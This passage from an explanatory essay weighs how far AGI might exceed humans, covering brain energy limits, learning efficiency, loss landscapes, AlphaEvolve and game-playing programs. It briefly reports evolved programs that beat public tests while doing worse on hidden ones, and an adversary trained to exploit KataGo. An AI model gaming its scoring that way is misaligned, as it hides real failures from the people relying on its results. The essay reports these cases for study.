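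The remaining energy goes to wiring, which fills most of the brain's volume. Cannell divides a wire into tiles about a nanometre long and assumes that passing a bit from one tile to the next uses at least as much energy as a switch. If the brain's fibres each carry an average of 10 bits a second, the wiring adds 0.1 to 1 watt.

The 8-bit precision figure is the weakest part of this argument. Cannell cites measurements of about 5 bits for synapses in the hippocampus, a region involved in memory. Five bits means 32 levels, which would require only about 1,000 particles. He argues that a minority of very precise synapses would still account for most of the total, since each extra bit of precision requires four times as many particles. But many synapses in the cortex fail to respond to a large share of the signals that reach them, which is hard to reconcile with 8-bit multiplication on every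 signal.

### The replies

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, by the pseudonymous DaemonicSigil, replies to Cannell that holding a bit securely may take 1 electronvolt, but a machine can recover most of that energy when it erases the bit, and only *kT* ln 2 has to become heat. Thermodynamics also doesn't require a computer to use many particles to multiply. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers digitally and discarding them erases at most 16 bits, so the minimum energy required is about 0.3 electronvolts, nearly 20,000 times less than Cannell's figure of 6,000. A bit can also be moved any distance without using energy, as when a hard drive drifts through space.

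This shows that Cannell's limits don't follow from thermodynamics alone. But the figure of 0.3 electronvolts assumes an ideal multiplier that handles all its intermediate results reversibly, whereas ordinary circuits discard them. Cannell replied that he had always meant conventional irreversible computers. When another commenter said his usual wording misled people, he agreed that he should at least say "limits for conventional computation".

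Yudkowsky's objection is simpler. He couldn't see how the brain could be close to any thermodynamic limit when passing on one signal takes so many irreversible movements. A synapse releases about 10,000 molecules and then takes them back up, while thousands of ions flow through the membrane and the cell has to pump them out again. Cannell answers that the large number of particles provides the precision. That explains why an analog device made of salty water needs so many, but it doesn't show that a different kind of device would need as many.

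An online prize contest about these claims drew over a hundred comments in 2023. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* lists four winners, all of whom had criticised parts of Cannell's argument: DaemonicSigil, Steven Byrnes, Ege Erdil and a commenter called spxtr. The organiser chose them for introducing new technical arguments, so the prizes don't establish who was right. However, he reported that he was sympathetic to Cannell at first and became "much more skeptical", particularly about the tile model of wires.

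Byrnes objected to that model because nothing in a short metal wire copies a bit from tile to tile. When the voltage rises at one end, it rises along the whole wire at practically the same time. Another entry gave a counterexample, a 100-metre coaxial cable carrying a 1-watt signal. By standard formulas, it could transmit 160 billion bits a second and lose about 0.06 femtojoules (10⁻¹⁵ joules) per bit per millimetre, whereas Cannell's supposed minimum was about 10. The cable refutes that minimum as a law of physics, but it is far too thick for a chip or a skull, so it doesn't show how to wire a small computer with so little energy. Unlike a wire, a nerve fibre does resemble the tile model, because it regenerates the signal all along its length.

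Modern chips offer another check on the narrower claim. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) puts the chips of the time at about 10¹³ operations per joule and cites an estimate that conventional designs could still improve about 200-fold. By Cannell's own count, the brain performs 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ operations per joule, so conventional chips could end up 20 to 200 times more efficient than the brain at arithmetic. But chips also use energy to move data. Cannell calculates that a graphics chip simulating a brain-sized network 100 times a second would need 300 kilowatts just to fetch connection strengths from memory a few centimetres away. The brain stores each strength in the synapse that uses it, and he is probably right that efficient machines will have to do something similar.

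### Speed and size

The gap in speed is much easier to establish. Neurons fire at most about 1,000 times a second, and their fastest fibres carry signals at about 100 metres a second. Computer chips are about a million times faster on both measures, running at around a billion cycles a second and sending signals at roughly half the speed of light.

Yudkowsky emphasises that slow neurons limit long chains of reasoning. If neurons can take about 100 steps a second, the brain can take no more than 100 steps in a row in one second, however many neurons work side by side. An ordinary processor can perform about 10¹⁴ steps in a row in a day. But the brain uses its few steps well. Cannell points out that people recognise objects in a tenth of a second to a second, which leaves time for only a dozen to a hundred stages of processing.

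Cannell attributes the brain's slowness to energy constraints. Even at the brain's very low voltages, electronic switches could run at millions of cycles a second. But the power needed rises in proportion to speed, so by his figures an artificial brain that used 10 watts at the brain's pace would use 10 kilowatts at a thousand times that speed and 10 megawatts at a million times. An animal could never supply that much power, but a large data centre could, so a machine's speed is limited mainly by how much electricity its owner will buy.

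Cooling also limits how compact a brain can be. Cannell estimates that the brain's components could fit into a space 10 to 100 times narrower, but that the smaller brain would be far too hot, reaching nearly 1,200 kelvin if it were ten times narrower. This calculation is unreliable because it assumes the brain loses heat by radiation, when blood carries the heat away. It also assumes a surface area of 0.01 square metres, when a sphere with the volume of a human brain has about 0.06. A smaller brain would still be harder to cool, but we can't infer much from these temperatures about how small a brain could be.

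Food and childbirth limited brain size during human evolution, and signal delay would be the next limit. The fastest nerve fibres carry a signal about 10 centimetres, roughly the width of the brain, in a millisecond, the shortest interval between a neuron's spikes. Most fibres are much slower. A brain ten times as wide would have to think more slowly or let its parts work more independently. An electronic signal covers about 150 kilometres in a millisecond, so a machine running at the brain's speed could be as large as a city without having longer signal delays than the brain.

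### Algorithms without a known limit

Yudkowsky infers from the brain's hardware that its algorithms are probably no closer to their limit than its neurons are to theirs. He also cites evidence from psychology. People have 10¹⁴ synapses but usually can't multiply two three-digit numbers without pencil and paper, and most fail simple logic puzzles at the first attempt. The chess program Deep Rybka 3 played far better than Garry Kasparov while using 2.8 billion operations a second, tens of thousands of times fewer than his brain performed even by the lower count.

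These examples show that on some tasks the brain wastes most of its computing power. Cannell accepts this for multiplication but not for tasks that mattered in evolution, such as seeing. Artificial networks trained on natural images develop filters much like those in the first visual area of the cortex, and mathematical work on efficient coding explains why such filters are good. So evolution seems to have found good algorithms for early vision but not for arithmetic. Scientific reasoning, planning and learning from other people fall somewhere in between, but there is little evidence about them.

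One could instead try to measure the brain's distance from a theoretical ideal. The best-known ideal is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. It considers every computer program that could have produced its observations and weights each by 2^(−*ℓ*), where *ℓ* is the program's length in bits, so simpler explanations count for more. It then takes the action with the highest expected reward.

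No computer can run AIXI. Hutter also defined a version that considers only programs up to a certain length and running time, but the work per decision doubles with each bit added to the length limit. With a limit of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of text, each decision would take more than 10³⁰⁰ steps. Measured against that, a human, a mouse and a supercomputer all fall short by about the same enormous amount. AIXI also isn't unique, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that some choices of language can make AIXI behave very badly.

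The same mathematics does limit how much data an ideal learner needs. If the shortest program describing the data's source is *K* bits long, an ideal predictor loses at most *K* bits of accuracy in total compared with one that knew the source from the start. But no method can calculate *K* in general, and nobody has a good estimate for human language, let alone for the physical world. Cannell argues that brains and deep learning systems already belong to the best broad class of learners, since their errors shrink as a power of the computation they use. But learners in the same class can differ by any constant factor, so one could need a million times as much data as another.

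### How much people learn from how little

Without a known ideal, researchers can only compare learners with each other. People learn from far fewer words than language models do. An English-speaking child has heard at most about 100 million words by the age of 13. Alibaba's Qwen3 models (2025) trained on about 36 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), more than 200,000 times as much text. OpenAI and Anthropic generally keep such figures secret, so researchers can't directly compare people with those companies' strongest 2026 models.

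However, the two learners end up with different knowledge. Qwen3 covers 119 languages and dialects as well as programming and mathematics, while a child of 13 knows one or two languages and little law or chemistry. The gap in the number of words needed is smaller for narrower tasks. The BabyLM Challenge asks researchers to train models on no more than 100 million words. In tests that mostly covered grammar and basic comprehension, the best entries in its first round, in 2023, beat some models trained on trillions of words. Current training methods seem to use words wastefully partly because text has been easy to get.

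Children also learn from much more than words. Cannell estimates that a person takes in about 10¹⁵ bits through the senses in a lifetime, after compression, while OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 on about 10¹² bits of text. By that measure, humans need more data than GPT-3 did. But most of those bits are visual, and children born blind still learn to talk at roughly the usual age, so the extra bits can't be essential for language.

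Games allow a cleaner comparison, because people and programs learn from the same kind of experience. A professional Go player learns from roughly a hundredth as many games as DeepMind's program AlphaZero needed to reach champion level. Cannell estimates that a professional plays about 40,000 games in ten years of training, and he puts AlphaZero's total at about the same number because of an arithmetic error. He counts 100,000 updates of 4,000 positions each as 4 million positions, when they make 400 million, or about 4 million games at his own rate of 100 positions per game. DeepMind reported 4.9 million games for the first version of AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor. A later program, EfficientZero, reached human-level scores on simple Atari video games after two hours of play, about as much practice as the human testers had. It made up for the short practice by simulating a huge number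 of possible moves.

People have a head start in all these comparisons because they are born with a brain shaped by evolution. No one knows how much this helps. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, far too little to specify every synapse, but a small amount of information about how to learn could replace a lot of data.

### Whether the brain is too large for a lifetime's data

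Cannell has also used results about language models to argue that the human brain is already bigger than a lifetime of experience can justify. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula to their prediction errors:

error = 1.69 + 406/*N*^0.34 + 411/*D*^0.28,

where *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable connection strengths) and *D* the number of training tokens. For a fixed amount of computation, the best results came from using about 20 tokens per parameter. The rule took the name of their model Chinchilla.

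If each synapse counts as one parameter, the brain has about 10¹⁴ parameters. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* puts a lifetime's experience at about 10 billion tokens, or 0.0001 per synapse. Under the Chinchilla rule, the optimum is about 20 tokens per parameter, which is 200,000 times as many. By that rule, the same computation would be better used on a brain with about 450 times fewer synapses that lived about 450 times as long. Davidson and colleagues likewise describe the brain as "severely undertrained".

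Cannell's estimate of 10 billion tokens is open to objection because nobody has defined how to convert experience into tokens. He counts five moments a second, day and night, for 64 years, but his other figures allow a very different answer.

| What counts as a token | Tokens | Tokens per synapse | Shortfall against 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A word heard by age 13 | 10⁸ | 0.000001 | 20 million times |
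| A fifth of a second of life | 10¹⁰ | 0.0001 | 200,000 times |
| Ten bits of compressed sensory input | 10¹⁴ | 1 | 20 times |

Counting parameters is no easier. If ten or twenty synapses did the work of one parameter, the last row would show almost no shortfall.

Calling the brain "too large" is also misleading, because the rule describes the best use of a computing budget, and a smaller brain would not have given our ancestors a life 450 times as long. For a fixed lifetime, more parameters always lower the error predicted by the formula. With 10 billion tokens, shrinking the brain from 10¹⁴ parameters to the 500 million that is optimal under the rule would raise the predicted error by about 0.44. But Cannell has a point about further growth, since making the brain ten times larger would lower the error by only 0.004, while doubling the experience would lower it by more than 0.1.

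All this assumes that brains follow the same formula as the models DeepMind trained, and the evidence suggests that they don't. The formula implies that a network of any size would still predict text poorly after reading only as many words as a child hears, yet children who have heard that many speak fluently. The constants in the brain's own curve must therefore be different, and researchers would need to know them to say whether a larger brain would have learned more.

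### Measured gaps and guesses

| Comparison | Size of the gap | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Signal and switching speed, brain against chips | about a million-fold | measured |
| Energy of a synaptic signal against the minimum for one bit | more than a million-fold | measured, but a signal may do the work of many bits |
| Energy per operation, brain against the best future conventional chips | 20 to 200-fold | estimated, leaving out memory |
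| Words needed to learn language, models against people | up to 200,000-fold, in people's favour | measured, but the learners end up knowing different things |
| Learning efficiency, brain against the best possible algorithm | 10⁴ to 10¹²-fold | guessed |

The last row comes from Davidson and colleagues, who call their paper a rough research note. They measure improvement by how much less computation a learner would need for the same result. Part of their range comes from better training, which would raise what a brain like ours could achieve without changing its algorithms. People spend little of their lives on focused study, and much of what they see and hear teaches them nothing useful.

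The rest comes from better algorithms, which the note gives four reasons to expect: biological constraints, people's need to coordinate through language, the large differences between people, and the fact that evolution is a blind search. The last reason isn't independent evidence here, because the question is whether blind search left the brain far from the best design. And harmful mutations could produce large differences between people however good the underlying design was.

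## What engineered search and current AI systems show

Step 4 of the inference is that engineers can reach designs that evolution could not. Evolution clearly had no route to some of their products, such as silicon chips. But most modern AI comes from training, an automatic search that improves a neural network by small steps, and such a search could in principle get stuck as a population does.

### Three ways to search

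A network's behaviour depends on its parameters, and its loss measures how badly it does on the training examples. Gradient descent calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss. It then moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats both steps many thousands of times.

Calculating all these slopes takes about three times as much work as running the network once, even for a network with a billion parameters. Testing those parameters one at a time would take a billion runs. Evolution has no equivalent of this slope calculation, because mutations arise regardless of whether they would help.

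Human designers can keep a prototype that doesn't work for as long as someone pays for it, and they can test a part before the rest exists. The Wright brothers measured about 200 wing shapes in a home-made wind tunnel and flew gliders before they added an engine. An optician can check a lens on a bench, even though a lens without a retina would be useless to an animal. Designers can therefore improve step by step toward many designs that a species could reach only by crossing a fitness valley.

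| | Mutation and selection | Gradient descent | Deliberate redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes in one step | a few random mutations per birth | every parameter, slightly | as many parts as the designers choose |
| Guide to the change | none beforehand | the slope of the loss | an idea of how the design should work |
| Way through a worse stage | drift and tunnelling | random noise in training, over small barriers | patience and money |
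| Main limitation | waiting for rare mutations | the architecture stays fixed | designers have to know what to change |

*Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, an essay on the pace of AI progress, compares gradient descent to learning within an animal's lifetime rather than to evolution. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in 20 years, and all of them are lost at death except what culture passes on. AI developers instead use most of their computing power to train one large model. By this account, evolution was a very wasteful way to produce ability, whether or not it had to cross fitness valleys.

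### Local minima in large networks

In training, lower loss is better, so a local minimum corresponds to a fitness peak and a barrier of high loss to a fitness valley. Researchers long feared that gradient descent would usually get stuck in poor local minima.

*Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2014) argued that such minima are rare in large networks. At a local minimum, the loss has to curve upwards in every direction. If each direction were equally likely to curve up or down, independently of the others, only about one flat point in 10³⁰ would be a minimum in a network with 100 parameters. Nearly all the rest would be saddle points, where the loss falls in at least one direction. The paper's argument rests on a more careful result about random functions, which is that flat points with high loss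 tend to have many directions in which the loss falls, so almost all minima have a loss close to the lowest possible. Tests on small networks trained on shrunken photographs and handwritten digits showed the same pattern. Saddle points still slow training, because the loss around them is almost flat.

*Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape* (2018) and *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs* (2018) reported that a curved path of low loss can connect two networks trained separately from different random starting points. A straight line between them usually crosses a high barrier.

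Part of that barrier comes from the order of the neurons. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, leaves the network's behaviour unchanged, so two similar networks can have very different lists of parameters. Putting the neurons in matching order can remove the barrier, but according to *BUMP* (2026), the first demonstration worked only for some types of network, made 16 to 32 times wider than usual. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) allowed for symmetries beyond neuron order and found straight paths with little or no barrier between transformers, the type of network behind today's language models.

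More recent work supports the 2018 picture for small versions of modern systems. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, trained language models with about 30 million parameters and matched them up in this way. The loss still rose by 0.18 to 0.45 along straight paths between the models, but by only 0.01 to 0.06 along paths with one bend. Similar models had a loss of about 3.5. Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, found low-loss paths for an image generator and for a model that matches pictures with captions. In *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026), accuracy stayed above 99.85% along the whole path between two networks that had learned a simple kind of arithmetic.

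These results concern particular networks. *Model Merging* (2026) cautions that the early theory gives no general theorem for deep networks, and size matters a great deal. Zhang and colleagues proved that in a simple two-layer network, the solutions favoured by any one of several common training methods form a single connected set if the network is wide enough. They also constructed a two-neuron network in which every path between the solutions favoured by two different methods crosses a barrier.

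The paths found between trained neural networks show that the biological argument that extra dimensions open routes around valleys can hold in a system with millions of dimensions. But they are limited evidence about evolution. A network's parameters change smoothly, while a single mutation can break a protein. Researchers also find these paths by starting with both endpoints, whereas a population has no information about where a better genotype lies. And because the paths connect networks that are about equally good, they don't show that training can get from a good network to a much better one.

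### Finding a better architecture

Gradient descent tunes the parameters of an architecture, but people choose the architecture itself, including the number and type of layers and the connections between them. Developers have no gradient to follow when they replace one type of layer with another, so they have to train the new version to find out how well it works. It may do worse than the old one until they have changed several other things as well. Architecture search is therefore more like evolution than gradient descent is, and fitness valleys may still block it. Developers save computation by testing ideas on small models first. OpenAI predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation.

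Neural networks may themselves be an example of people crossing a valley. During the 1990s and 2000s, other methods were often better at recognising objects in photographs, and most researchers used those. Geoffrey Hinton and a few other groups kept working on networks. In 2012 he and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, won the main image-recognition contest with an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. Their success needed fast graphics chips, more than a million labelled photographs and better training methods, all at once. This fits well with Alexander's account of slack, which includes academic tenure as an example. The case is imperfect, though, because the intermediate stages had some value. Banks were already using neural networks to read cheques in the 1990s.

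*Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, an essay written when GPT-3 was new, argues that people will design the learning algorithm for AGI themselves. Automatic search works best for programs that are complicated but quick to test, such as a network that labels images, whereas learning algorithms rest on fairly simple principles and can take weeks to test. The essay adds that people had invented every well-known learning algorithm at the time, but there have since been exceptions. In 2023 Google researchers used an evolutionary search to find a training method called Lion, and in 2025 a DeepMind team reported that an automatic search had found a rule for learning from rewards that beat human-designed rules on Atari games.

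### Evolution guided by a language model

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that combines selection with informed changes. The system keeps a database of programs, and a language model reads some of the better ones and proposes an edit. The system runs the new program, scores it and adds it to the database. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes the language model as the source of mutations and the scoring program as the fitness function.

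One edit by AlphaEvolve can change several parts of a program together, unlike most mutations in biology. Its best-known result came from making 15 such edits to a program that searches for faster ways to multiply matrices (grids of numbers). The edits changed the program's starting values, optimisation method and measure of error, among other things. The improved program found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous record, for methods that also work on larger matrices when applied repeatedly, was 49, set in 1969.

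The database also builds in some slack by keeping programs that aren't the best overall. It borrows from two earlier methods. One divides the programs into separate "islands", much like Wright's partly isolated groups, and the other keeps the best program of each kind even if programs of other kinds score higher. When Novikov and colleagues switched evolution off and gave the language model the same starting program every time, results were clearly worse.

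The system was tested on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and improved on it for about 20%. The table gives some of the gains, including ones from Google DeepMind's update, *AlphaEvolve* (2026).

| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Spheres that can touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions | 592 | 593 |
| Upper bound in Erdős's minimum overlap problem | 0.380926 | 0.380924 |
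| Running speed of a program used to train Google's Gemini models | expert design | 23% faster |
| Computing capacity in Google's data centres | existing scheduler | 0.7% recovered |
| Power-grid problems for which a network finds a workable solution | 14% | over 88% |
| Errors in detecting genetic variants | existing model | 30% fewer |

The mathematical gains are small, but much larger ones may be possible. In the sphere problem, mathematicians had proved only that the answer can't exceed 868, so the optimum could be 593 or hundreds more. The practical gains are sometimes much larger, though Google DeepMind measured them itself and chose which ones to publish.

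Later systems use the same approach. *CodeEvolve* (2025), which is open-source, reports matching or beating AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) examined 121 runs of four such systems to see where the gains came from. The most common kind of edit only adjusted numerical settings. Edits that changed a program's structure were rarer but more likely to raise its score. In a typical run, about 30% of added lines were exact copies of lines that the same lineage had deleted earlier.

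They also took mathematical programs from the middle of runs and tuned their settings with a standard method in only 24 trials. In 13 of 15 cases, this matched or beat the best program of the whole run. So the later part of these searches mostly climbed a nearby peak. The early part may have included larger jumps, but the final programs were typically only four to six edits from the starting ones, so none had crossed a wide valley by many small steps.

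These systems also depend on people to define success. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out which goals and constraints would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. A poor scoring rule can misdirect the search, as it did in some runs studied by Pelleriti and colleagues, where programs improved on public tests but did worse on hidden ones. A scoring rule for general intelligence would be much harder to write than one for matrix multiplication.

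### Chess, Go and draughts

Board games offer a direct measure of how far performance can go beyond the best people. In the Elo rating system, a player rated *D* points below an opponent expects to score

1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400))

points per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. Magnus Carlsen's highest rating, the best any human chess player has reached, is 2,882. The strongest version of the program Stockfish has a rating of about 3,650 on a leading computer list. Taken literally, the gap of nearly 770 points means that Carlsen at his peak would get about one draw in 40 games and lose the rest. The gap is only approximate because programs on such lists play each other, not people.

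In Go, David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind (2017) rated several versions of their program on a single scale.

| Program | Rating | Result against people |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero's network, without looking ahead | 3,055 | none |
| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 | beat the European champion 5–0 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 | beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 | beat leading professionals 60–0 online |
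| AlphaGo Zero | 5,185 | none |

By the Elo formula, AlphaGo Lee would win about one game in 4,000 against AlphaGo Zero, and it lost all 100 games they played. Ratings from games between related programs can exaggerate differences in strength, but the gap is clearly real. In 2018 a program made by the Chinese company Tencent beat Ke Jie, then one of the world's top players, even though he started with a two-stone advantage.

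The first row of the table helps explain the gap. Without looking ahead, AlphaGo Zero's network was weaker than the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion. Looking ahead added more than 2,000 rating points, and a computer can examine possible future moves far faster than a person can. Newer networks play better without looking ahead, but speed still accounts for a large part of the machines' advantage in both games. Neurons are about a million times slower than chips, and no known set of mutations would change that. The gap is therefore more likely to be due to the material brains are made of than to a fitness valley.

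Go also shows that people can be well below their own limit. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They compared the estimated chance of winning after each move with the chance after the move a superhuman program would have chosen. The quality of play had changed little for decades, but it improved markedly after AlphaGo's victories. Players also tried more new moves, and those moves became better. Their brains had not changed, so some of the earlier gap between people and programs was due to a lack of knowledge.

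A program can be far better than any human and still have serious weaknesses. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to exploit KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The opponent won nearly all its games, so KataGo was evidently not close to perfect play. Kellin Pelrine, an American amateur, learned the opponent's strategy and won 14 of 15 games against a program based on KataGo on an online Go server.

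In draughts, by contrast, the best people had almost no room left to improve. Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved in 2007 that the game is a draw if both sides play perfectly, and Marion Tinsley, the greatest human player, had lost fewer than ten games in about 40 years. Chess programs may also be approaching perfect play, because the best ones now draw almost every game they play against each other from the normal starting position. The gap between the best people and the optimum evidently varies widely from one task to another, even among board games.

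### Mathematics, puzzles and long programming tasks

A score above the best human's shows that people fall below the best possible performance on that task, but it doesn't show how far below or why evolution didn't get them there. Many tests of AI show less than this because some people can reach the maximum score.

The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, has a maximum score of 42. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of its six problems and scored 35, enough for a gold medal, but five students scored full marks. Both models worked in ordinary language within the contest's two sessions of four and a half hours, and the organisers' graders marked DeepMind's answers. Research problems have no maximum score. AlphaEvolve's new constructions went beyond anything mathematicians had found, and Google DeepMind says the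 system has since helped to solve problems posed by Paul Erdős.

François Chollet designed the ARC puzzles to test reasoning on problems that people can't prepare for. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. In December 2024 OpenAI's model o3, which had trained on public examples, used an enormous amount of computing power to score 87.5% on puzzles that OpenAI could not see in advance. Volunteers in a separate study averaged 64% on a comparable public set. Later models have done better than o3, but nearly every puzzle in that study was solved by at least one volunteer, so even a perfect score would be little evidence of how far intelligence can exceed the human level.

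Long programming contests are more informative, because competitors look for the best answer they can find to a problem whose optimum nobody knows. At the finals of one such contest in July 2025, an OpenAI model competed for ten hours against some of the world's best programmers and came second to Przemysław Dębiak of Poland. In December, an agent made by the Japanese company Sakana AI beat about 800 people to win a four-hour contest run by the same organisers. It did so partly by generating and testing far more candidate programs than a person could in the time. As in Go, much of the advantage came from speed, which doesn't require a better way of thinking.

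## What follows for how far AGI might exceed humans

The inference from fitness valleys to superhuman machines had five steps, some better supported than others. Step 1, that selection mainly keeps changes that help immediately, is sound if "mainly" allows for drift and tunnelling. Step 2, that populations rarely reach designs behind valleys, holds only for some valleys. Mammals have crossed shallow ones two mutations wide, but a population the size of our ancestors' would almost never cross a valley of four or five mutational steps with a 1% fitness loss at each, unless it found a detour.

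The weak step is step 3, which holds that better designs for thinking than the human brain lie behind fitness valleys our ancestors could not cross. Bird-like neuron density and a better way of learning are both candidates, but nobody has shown that either would work in a human-sized brain. Nor has anyone shown that a valley kept our ancestors from either one, since the need for more food and a slower childhood might have been enough to prevent it. Nobody can test step 4, that engineers can reach those designs, until someone says what the designs are.

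Step 5, that the headroom above humans is large, could be true even if step 3 is false and this argument for it fails. Chips switch about a million times faster than neurons, which would help a machine even if the brain had the best design that neurons allow. If populations cross valleys easily, the brain is probably not stuck on a poor peak, but its design could still fall short for other reasons.

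### Four sources of headroom

Only one of the four sources below depends directly on how well evolution crosses valleys.

| Source of headroom | Example | Depends on valley crossing? |
|---|---|---|
| Climbing that selection had not finished | common gene variants that slightly lower ability | not directly |
| Peaks behind valleys | a way of learning that needs several changes at once | yes |
| Bodily constraints that machines lack | slow neurons, a 20-watt energy supply, the width of a pelvis | no |
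| A goal other than reproduction | mathematical skill that brought no extra children | no |

If fitness valleys are easy to cross, a lineage might even have more climbing left to do, because it could have only just reached the slope of a new peak.

Bostrom and colleagues point out that there has been little selection for reading or formal mathematics in particular, as opposed to general learning. They suspect that fairly minor changes to the brain could greatly improve both, perhaps by reassigning some cortex from smell or navigation. We don't need a fitness valley to explain why humans lack such changes, since evolution was selecting for other things.

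John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, gave a similar list in a 2023 comment on the forum LessWrong. He expected engineers to beat evolution by improving features too recent to be well tuned, by redesigning nonlocally (jumping from one local optimum to somewhere else), and by escaping limits imposed by the ancestral environment or the living body. He included selection for general ability in the last category, since a slowly changing environment can reward narrow habits. Wentworth thought there was ample room for improvement above the human level, but he expected the great majority of it to come from the changed limits rather than from redesign.

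Cannell, who disagrees with him about how fast AI will advance, replied that little in the human brain is new, because it is a standard primate brain made larger, with language added. But he agreed that technology beats biology by using rare materials and high energies that cells can't handle. So two people on opposite sides of the wider argument both think the main advantage of machines comes from something other than designs that evolution couldn't reach across fitness valleys.

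### An illustrative calculation

The figures in the next table are invented and only show how much the valley share could matter. Suppose each source multiplies the useful thinking a mind can do in a year by a fixed factor.

| Source | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Unfinished climbing | 3 | 3 |
| Peaks behind valleys | 10 | 1,000 |
| Bodily constraints | 1,000 | 10 |
| A different goal | 3 | 3 |
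| All four | 90,000 | 90,000 |
| All except valleys | 9,000 | 90 |

If fitness valleys blocked no improvements in intelligence, the total falls tenfold in case A and a thousandfold in case B. In powers of ten, that removes about a fifth of the headroom in A and three-fifths in B. Even the remaining factor of 90 in case B would put machines far ahead of people. Case A seems closer to the truth, because the speed gap is large and well measured, while nobody has measured the gain from any design that a valley kept evolution from reaching. But a millionfold advantage in switching speed may not produce an equally large advantage in thinking.

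Real shares would overlap. Some gains would be counted twice, because a valley can be the reason a trait has not had time to evolve. Removing a constraint can also remove a valley. If each step towards a better brain lowered fitness only because it used more food, a designer with plenty of electricity could take the same steps and gain from each one.

Improvements in intelligence can also make each other more valuable. Yudkowsky imagines a mutation that lets the brain do the same work with 19% of the body's energy instead of 20%. If extra thinking were worth little, selection would then favor smaller brains that used less energy. Our ancestors' brains instead grew about fourfold, so he infers that better algorithms made additional brain tissue more valuable. By making it easier to get energy from food, cooking could also explain some of that growth, but in machines, too, a better learning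 method is worth more on a larger computer.

One bottleneck can cancel most of a gain. A scientist who spends half her time thinking and half waiting for experiments would get only about twice as much done if she thought a thousand times faster.

### Why evolution has not already done it

In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) ask why a proposed improvement to the body has not already evolved, a question they call the "evolutionary optimality challenge". They accept three kinds of answer: evolution's own limits, such as fitness valleys or lack of time, may have prevented it; conditions may have changed since the trait evolved; or we may want something other than reproductive success.

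Someone who can't answer the challenge should suspect a hidden drawback. If a drug improves mathematical ability, and nobody can explain either how better mathematics would have lowered fitness or why evolution missed it, the drug probably has an unnoticed side effect, which might be serious. For Bostrom and Sandberg, a good answer to the challenge removes this reason for suspicion but doesn't prove that the drug will work.

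For a machine, part of the challenge is easy to meet. Cells can't make silicon chips, so brains don't contain any. But Bostrom and Sandberg also require that evolution couldn't have got the same result by any other means. Cells could presumably have carried out many different learning rules, so anyone who claims that some algorithm learns far better than the brain with the same amount of computation still has to explain why neurons don't use it. A fitness valley is one possible explanation, and this is where valleys matter most to the case for AGI.

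The same chapter describes traps that evolution could not escape even if it were good at crossing fitness valleys. Peacocks would probably do better as a species with smaller tails, but a male with a smaller tail would find no mate. One copy of the sickle-cell gene protects against malaria and two cause a dangerous anaemia, so the ideal is for everyone to have exactly one. Inheritance prevents this, because each child of two parents with one copy has a 25% chance of getting two. Neither trap fits well under the four sources of headroom, so that list is incomplete.

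The pseudonymous essayist gwern calls the same reasoning Algernon's law and uses it to explain why most supplements sold to raise intelligence fail. Evolution would probably have already found any simple chemical change that made people cleverer without drawbacks. In a reply to a critic, gwern cites as a demonstration the hypothesis that the gene variants behind some inherited diseases among Ashkenazi Jews also raise intelligence. This is poor evidence because the population was once very small, and drift alone could have made the harmful variants common.

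The psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig make a similar argument from trade-offs in a paper on why we aren't smarter already, which Scientific American discusses in *Ritalin and Other Cognitive-Enhancing Drugs Probably Won't Make You Smarter*. JanBrauner (2019), in *The evolutionary argument against cognitive enhancement research is weak*, replies that iodine supplements and coffee both seem to work. Iodine mostly corrects a deficiency, which the law allows, so coffee is the better counterexample, though a modest one.

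Algernon's law is a reasonable guide to whether a pill could make people smarter. It is a much weaker reason to doubt that AGI could far exceed humans, because the law concerns small changes to a body that selection has already tuned, and designing an intelligence in silicon is not a small change.

### What evolution was selecting for

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano published an essay on takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. He was answering the argument that AI will leap ahead suddenly because humans did, within a few million years of separating from chimpanzees. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes him as inheriting the gradualist side of the takeoff debate from the economist Robin Hanson.

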